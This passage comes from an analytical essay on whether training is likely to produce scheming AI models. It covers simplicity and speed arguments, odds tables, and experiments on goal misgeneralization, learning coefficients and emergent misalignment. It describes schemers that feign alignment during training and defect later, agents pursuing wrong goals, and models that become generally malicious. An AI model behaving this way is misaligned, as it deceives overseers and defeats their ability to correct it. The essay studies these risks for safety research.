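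Carlsmith also points out that if training strongly favours simple goals and the route it takes doesn't matter, a schemer should end up with one of the simplest long-term goals, whatever its training was about. If "maximize hydrogen" happened to be the simplest, a model trained to collect gold coins could end up wanting hydrogen. He is sceptical of this, and most stories about schemers give them a goal that grew out of training, such as wanting gold things forever. Someone could reply that training makes the things it involves simpler to pursue. But training involves the intended goal and the reward more than almost anything else, so this would also reduce g.

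### What it costs to scheme

Hubinger's view that a schemer's weights are no more complex sets s at about zero. Carlsmith thinks scheming plausibly takes additional parameters, because a schemer has to reason about why reward is useful to it and about when to stop cooperating, and a network may need dedicated machinery for that. In a comment on Belrose and Pope's post, he wrote that the "extra cognitive faff" of scheming seems more important to him than the simpler goals it allows, which in the formula means that s is greater than g.

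Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, give a reason to expect a large s in an imitation learner, a system trained to predict what a human would do. They consider a network that contains a scheming "subagent", a part with its own goals. For the scheme to make sense, the subagent must believe that it is running on a computer on Earth, that its outputs during training affect how its parameters will change, and that its later outputs will affect the outside world. Cohen and Hutter argue that the training data doesn't lead to these beliefs, because the subagent would do its job equally well if it believed that the world ends when the current calculation does. It would also need a view about which thing in the world is "itself", which planning programs don't need to work well. Specifying all these beliefs makes the description longer.

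Their other argument compares the schemer with a network that has no subagent. Another part of the scheming network must work out what a human would do, because training rewards that answer. During training, the subagent only approves it, which Cohen and Hutter write that a rock could do. Any common inductive bias should therefore replace the subagent with something that always approves, since this saves all the resources the subagent uses. They admit that this isn't a knockdown argument.

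The comparison is less favourable to the aligned model when developers train a model to plan and act in the world. An aligned model then needs a planner with a goal just as much as a schemer does, so training can't save bits by removing the planner. Cohen and Hutter limit their conclusion to imitation learners and think that other types of AI are dangerous. Even the beliefs they consider unnatural would take fewer extra bits in an agent that has to understand its own situation to do its work. Hubinger expects models that carry out tasks in the world to need this understanding.

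### Limits on speed and size

As Hubinger concedes, a bias towards fast models would make training less likely to produce schemers, because a model that wants gold coins needs at least a couple of extra steps to conclude that it should do what its developers want for now.

How much running time would count depends on the penalty. If doubling a model's running time adds a penalty of one bit, a schemer that runs 10% slower has a penalty of about 0.14 bits, and odds of 512 to 1 in its favor become 465 to 1. If each extra step adds a penalty of one bit and scheming takes 20 extra steps, the same odds become 1 to 2,048.

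Neither penalty closely matches how an ordinary neural network works, since the network takes the same number of steps on every input whether it schemes or not. Belrose objected to Hubinger's use of speed and circuit-size biases on these grounds, because deep learning adjusts the parameters of a circuit whose structure, size and running time are fixed. Hubinger replied that restricting the analysis to algorithms of a fixed size is easy and that he usually does so, but Belrose didn't see how this could work. The size of a fixed network mainly sets an upper limit on what training can produce. If the schemer's reasoning doesn't fit, training can't produce it. If it fits only by taking neurons away from the task, the schemer gets less reward, so its performance on the training data differs from an aligned model's.

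Developers could lower that ceiling by choosing smaller networks, but Hubinger expects this to make the models worse. He points to translation tests that varied the size of a language model. The smallest models that fit the training data almost perfectly did worst on new data, and larger ones did better. He concludes that algorithms that use little computation don't generalize well, because the patterns in real data are simple but not necessarily quick to compute. The tests are indirect evidence for this because a smaller network has both fewer parameters and less computation, so they don't separate the effect of limiting an algorithm's computation from the effect of limiting its length.

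A penalty on average running time might work better than a ceiling. A model that writes out its reasoning can stop early on easy questions, and developers can reward it for being brief. Hubinger thinks this could make scheming a waste of effort on easy inputs. On hard inputs, where the model has to reason at length anyway, scheming might still be the easiest way to a good answer. He once hoped that a bias towards small circuits would rule out deception, but has since concluded that it doesn't.

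### How many bits developers have to make up

Hubinger describes developers as being some number of bits "underwater". In the formula, this is g − s − log₂(1/q), which comes to 9 for odds of 512 to 1. Each bit of pressure against schemers halves the odds. If developers are 10 bits underwater, he thinks a fairly simple technique such as combining several models might be enough, but if they are 10,000 bits underwater, they may have to rebuild the training process completely. When a commenter asked how his probabilities would change if training pushed two or four times as hard against deception, he answered that this is only one or two bits, and that he would be surprised if the gap were that small in either direction.

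Ordinary training examples won't separate the two kinds of model, but developers could set traps, situations in which a schemer would mistakenly think it could safely misbehave. Training against that misbehavior would eliminate the careless schemers and leave those that can recognize a trap, which would increase s. But Hubinger expects the increase to be small, because a schemer only has to become a little more cautious. He puts more hope in interpretability tools, which examine a network's inner workings and could in principle distinguish two models that behave alike.

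### Does every reasonable measure disfavour what we want?

Since g, s and q depend on how we measure description length, a conclusion that doesn't would be useful. One comes from Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and was the commenter who told Davis that AIs end up with the wrong goals under every reasonable weighting. He thinks training doesn't naturally produce a model with human values or one that defers to people.

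His claim is easier to defend for misalignment in general than for scheming. A model with an ordinary wrong goal needs no extra reasoning, so s doesn't apply to it. But it isn't trying to look aligned, so developers can eliminate it with an example on which its goal leads to the wrong answer. In the limit that Hubinger considers, where developers have found all such examples, the only models left are schemers and those whose goals always agree with the intended one in training. Then s matters again, and two of the cases in the table of odds favour the aligned model by 2,048 to 1. Habryka would have to show that no reasonable measure gives values like those to establish the claim for schemers. Such values are not far-fetched if the intended goal is only a short reference to a concept that the model already has.

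Another commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* doubted that serious arguments for scheming had ever given every goal the same weight. The commenter thought people were estimating how complicated various goals are for a model with a given world model. The commenter found those estimates dubious too, because people had to assume a goal slot and a separate world model, then guess how the world model represents things.

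Counting functions would avoid those guesses, but only by ignoring what they are about. Return to the example in which the intended goal takes 30 bits and there are 2⁴⁰ schemers' goals of 45 bits each, and suppose for simplicity that each goal corresponds to one function:

| Extra reasoning (s) | Odds of schemer to aligned, counting functions | Odds of schemer to aligned, weighting by description length |
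|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 1.1 trillion to 1 | 34 million to 1 |
| 20 bits | 1.1 trillion to 1 | 32 to 1 |
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion to 1 | 1 to 32,768 |

The count of functions stays the same however hard it is to scheme.

Counting parameter settings would automatically account for how much both goals and reasoning constrain the parameters, without any assumption about goal slots or description lengths. But even with a complete list of functions and their volumes, we wouldn't know which functions belong to schemers. We would have to sort them by what each model would do given a real chance to seize power, which we can't determine from its answers on the training data.

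## Experiments that compare two ways of fitting the same training data

In small experiments, researchers can sort models by how they fit the training data, which nobody can do for schemers. They design a task that a model can learn in two ways, train the model, and test it on inputs where the two ways produce different behaviour. Most of these experiments show only which way the model learned, but a few also measure something related to volume.

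### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a coin, but it learned to run to the right instead. The agent starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. When they put the coin in a random place, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent kept its skills in the new levels but used them for the wrong goal.

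An agent that ignores coins still bumps into many of them. In the experiments for *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. To account for accidental pickups, Langosco and colleagues compared their agent with an imaginary one that can't see the coin. Their agent missed the coin less often than the imaginary one, even when it had trained only on levels with the coin at the end, so it hadn't ignored the coin completely.

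Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels produced the improvement that Davis pointed to, and more randomization helped further. In a replication for *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere, though it had never trained with one in the left or middle. The rule "go for the coin if it is near the end, and otherwise run right" would also have fitted the training levels, but the agent learned the more general one.

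A few training levels that distinguish the intended goal from a substitute don't always prevent training from producing the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, point out that Langosco and colleagues tested nothing between 0 and 2%. They built three maze games for a simulated mouse and varied the share of training levels in which the two goals required different behaviour. When the substitute for "reach the cheese" was "go to the top-left corner", standard training produced the wrong goal until the share reached about 10%. The threshold was also about 10% in a game where the mouse could collect keys for their own sake instead of using them to open chests. It was about 1% in a game where the cheese usually lay on a dish and the mouse could learn to look for the dish.

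The wrong goal can persist because it loses little reward. If only 1% of the levels separate the two goals, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1% of the available reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained agents on levels that an adversary picked, where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score. The strongest version of this method avoided the wrong goal in all three games, even when only one training level in 100,000 separated the goals. But it had to calculate the best possible score for each level and, like moving the coin, it wouldn't expose a schemer.

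Langosco and colleagues attribute goal misgeneralization mostly to inductive bias. They suggest that a substitute goal may rely on simpler features, which fits a volume argument, or may be easier to learn because the agent achieves it more often. The second explanation concerns the path training takes, and it could hold whatever the volumes are.

Langosco and colleagues' other tests show how much the result depends on the learner. In one maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 tests, which agrees with Hubinger's remark that networks prefer colour to shape. In the coin game, the same training gave two components of the agent different wrong goals. One component chose the agent's moves, and the other estimated how well it was doing. When the researchers made the wall at the end of the level passable,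 the estimates were highest at the wall, where the coin used to be, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there.

### When the worse fit wins

A mouse that heads for the corner does slightly worse in training than one that heads for the cheese, so it is odd that training ever settles on the corner. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, give an explanation based on singular learning theory. They compare a simple misaligned solution with a more complicated aligned one that has a lower loss. For a Bayesian learner that has seen n examples,

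ln(odds of misaligned to aligned) ≈ Δλ·ln n − n·Δℓ

where Δλ is the amount by which the aligned solution's learning coefficient is larger, and Δℓ is the amount by which the misaligned solution's loss is higher.

Suppose Δλ is 10 and Δℓ is 0.01. The learner favours the misaligned solution until it has seen about 9,100 examples, and the aligned one after that. If the two losses are equal, this switch never happens, and the odds in favour of the misaligned solution are about n¹⁰, which is 10³⁰ after a thousand examples and 10⁶⁰ after a million. A schemer and an aligned model have equal losses by assumption, so on this account more data of the same kind would only raise the odds of the one with the smaller learning coefficient. We can't tell from the formula which one that is.

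Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that when two solutions fit the same training data, training will often find the misaligned one. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, and a shortcut that agrees with them on most training examples may need fewer effective parameters. They argue that developers need to understand how patterns in the data shape a network's internal structure, because most methods for aligning models change the training data, for example by adding examples of good answers or people's ratings. They answer those who expect trial and error to be enough, since it has worked so far, by noting that early engineers built steam engines without much theory but needed thermodynamics once the pressures became dangerous.

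The simpler solution can be the better one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe an experiment by Carroll and colleagues (2025) in which small transformers first approached a solution that generalized, with a low estimated learning coefficient, and later reached one that memorized, with a higher coefficient. Stopping training early would have produced a network that generalized better.

### The learning coefficient of a wrong goal

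Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) came closest to making this kind of measurement for goals, in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They extended the theory to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with regret, the gap between an agent's average reward and the best possible average. They trained a simulated mouse on a simplified version of the corner game, with no inner walls. The cheese appeared in a random cell in 60% of training episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest.

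The mice typically learned in stages, staying with one strategy for a long time and then switching quickly to a better one. Elliott and colleagues estimated the learning coefficient at several points in each stage for 25 trained mice:

| Stage | What the mouse does | Average learning coefficient | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
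| 2 | Goes to the corner and takes the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Goes to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

The intended behaviour has a coefficient about 203 higher than corner-seeking. Roughly, each time we halve the tolerance for error, the region around a cheese-seeking mouse shrinks by a factor of 2²⁰³ more than the region around a corner-seeking one. By the formula above, with regret in place of loss, a corner-seeker whose average reward was 0.01 lower would stay ahead for about 250,000 episodes. (The 0.01 is only an example.)

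These results fit the claim that training reaches simple wrong goals before complicated right ones. They don't give the volume of either goal, since a learning coefficient isn't a volume. The coefficient also varies between parameter settings that behave alike. Late in stage 3, the estimated coefficient gradually fell although the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. The corner-seeking mouse also had a lower reward than the cheese-seeking one, which training eventually produced, so volume wasn't deciding between goals with equal reward.

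Training also didn't have to pass through the wrong goal. When Elliott and colleagues changed the game so that a slow route to the cheese reduced the reward by less, the mice in two sets of runs skipped stage 2. They consider the exact relationship between their idealized learner and SGD an open question. They suggest that gathering resources may be simpler to represent than a separate strategy for each environment, so training might produce it even when it earns somewhat less reward, but they didn't test this.

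### Making one solution more expensive

If learning coefficients influence which solution training finds, developers might be able to change the outcome by changing the coefficients. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tried this with small transformers that had to classify strings of brackets. One rule requires the brackets to be properly nested, while the other requires only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The string "())(" has two of each but isn't properly nested, so the rules classify it differently. Both rules classify all the training data correctly.

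Wang and Murfet estimated how giving more weight to each training string would change the learning coefficient of each rule. Then they trained new networks on data adjusted to raise the coefficient of the rule they didn't want. The share of networks that learned each rule shifted as they predicted. The strings that mattered most were almost nested or had almost equal counts.

Unlike moving the coin, giving extra weight to strings that both rules classify correctly doesn't give either rule a lower loss. A similar method would be very useful against schemers, because developers wouldn't have to catch a schemer misbehaving to use it. But Wang and Murfet could study networks that used each rule, while a developer worried about schemers has no example to measure. Murfet also worked on *You Are What You Eat* and the experiment with the mouse, so this evidence comes from closely connected groups.

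Other researchers have compared competing solutions in grokking, the late switch from memorizing to a general rule. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) derives formulas for the learning coefficients of small networks and reports that estimates of the coefficient track the moment when a network starts to generalize. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026), whose title refers to the geometry of parameter space and not to AI goals, describes a search for competing solutions. The researchers split the examples of an arithmetic task into halves and looked for networks that fit one half and failed on the other. They found such networks easily with little data, but with much more data they couldn't find any that fit even the training half. They call this a proxy and not a direct measurement of volume, since a failed search may mean only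 that their method couldn't reach a solution in the time allowed.

### Bad advice and general malice

The experiments closest to chatbot behaviour take a model already trained to be safe and train it further on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code or giving risky financial advice. The model often starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. A model could fit the financial data, for example, either by giving bad advice only about money (the narrow solution) or by becoming malicious in general (the general solution).

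Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that Soligo and colleagues (2026) found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability. The blog post *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* summarizes *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* as showing that the general solution consistently reaches a lower loss on the narrow data.

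The generally malicious solution has a lower loss than the narrow one, whereas the comparison between a schemer and an aligned model assumes equal losses. Because gradient descent reduces the loss, this difference would favour general malice even if the two solutions had the same volume. The result still counts against the expectation that training produces the narrowest behaviour that explains the data. It isn't evidence for scheming, because a model that openly gives malicious answers isn't hiding anything.

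In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution in a different way. They trained one model on risky financial advice using 29 different schedules for the size of the training steps, then looked for pairs of runs in which the one with lower training loss also behaved clearly better on other topics. The differences they found were small and shrank as they tested the models on more questions, as we would expect from noise. In most of their experiments with other models and data, a lower loss on the bad advice went with greater general misalignment.

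This is consistent with a narrow solution that occupies little of the parameter space near the starting model. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that all their runs may have ended in the same region. We can't infer how large the other regions are from 29 schedules with one model and one data set.

Their other results suggest that the starting model and the erosion of earlier training also matter. They trained models on chemistry answers from a public question site, using the most upvoted answers in one data set and the most downvoted in another. Even the upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though less than the downvoted ones. A model hardly needs a malicious character to give good chemistry answers, so some of the effect may come from further training eroding its earlier safety training. The misaligned models' scores on individual questions also had a correlation of about 0.3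 with those of the original model before any safety training.

Researchers also disagree about how to measure emergent misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad examples had answers of different lengths. Once the researchers removed that difference, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. There is also disagreement over whether mixing in harmless data prevents emergent misalignment, and *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* traces much of it to the standard test, whose results depend on the length of the questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes evidence that scores for the same answers shift substantially when the judge or threshold changes, and concludes that it is still unclear why narrow training generalizes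 so broadly.

To compare the volume of general malice with that of narrow bad advice, someone has to decide which models count as generally malicious. If a different judge moved many models from one group to the other, the volumes would change too.

### Why norms and noise aren't volumes

Efficiency and stability are appealing because we can measure them for a single model. One way to measure efficiency is by the norm, or size, of the change to the starting parameters that a solution needs to reach a given loss. To measure stability, we can add random noise to the parameters and see how much the loss rises.

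The size of the parameter change a solution needs and the solution's stability are each related to part of what determines a volume. Suppose we draw parameter changes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The probability density at a change of norm r is then proportional to e^(−r²/2), so it is about 3.6 billion times as high at a norm of 10 as at a norm of 12. A solution that needs a smaller change therefore lies where the density is higher. Stability is related to the size of the region around the solution. If one solution tolerates changes 1% larger than another does in each of 1,000 directions, its region is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, times as large.

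The two measures can rank the solutions differently, and in this example the difference in norm would matter far more. But with 10,000 directions, the same 1% in each direction would multiply the size of the region by about 10⁴³, and the difference in stability would matter more. So a small advantage on one measure doesn't determine which solution has the greater volume.

Sensitivity to noise, like sharpness, is a property of the parameter setting, so two settings that produce the same behaviour can differ in it. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) proves a result about deep linear networks, which leave out the nonlinear step in each neuron. Many settings of such a network fit the training data equally well, but only a special family of them minimises the expected loss when noise disturbs the parameters.

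Direct estimates of a region's size have a related problem. As *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* explains, the usual method counts only the points that a straight line from the trained network can reach without crossing a high-loss area. Further training of language models also often uses LoRA, which keeps the original parameters fixed and adjusts a small set of added ones. A comparison of solutions found with LoRA covers only the space of those added parameters around one particular model, so it could give a different answer from a comparison over all the model's parameters.

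### A schemer against an aligned model

No published measurement seems to compare the volume of a scheming model with that of an aligned one. The nearest case is the mouse that preferred the corner, which behaved differently from the intended mouse both during and after training.

Researchers have begun to apply singular learning theory to much larger networks, as in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026). The paper also explains that a change in the learning coefficient doesn't identify which computation has changed. Either an honest model or a schemer could therefore have a low coefficient.

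Researchers could deliberately train a schemer and an aligned model that give the same answers on the training data, then estimate the learning coefficient of each. This would be a fairer comparison than the ones above, because neither would have a lower loss. But it would cover only one of many possible schemers, and that one may sit in a different part of parameter space from any that would arise by accident.
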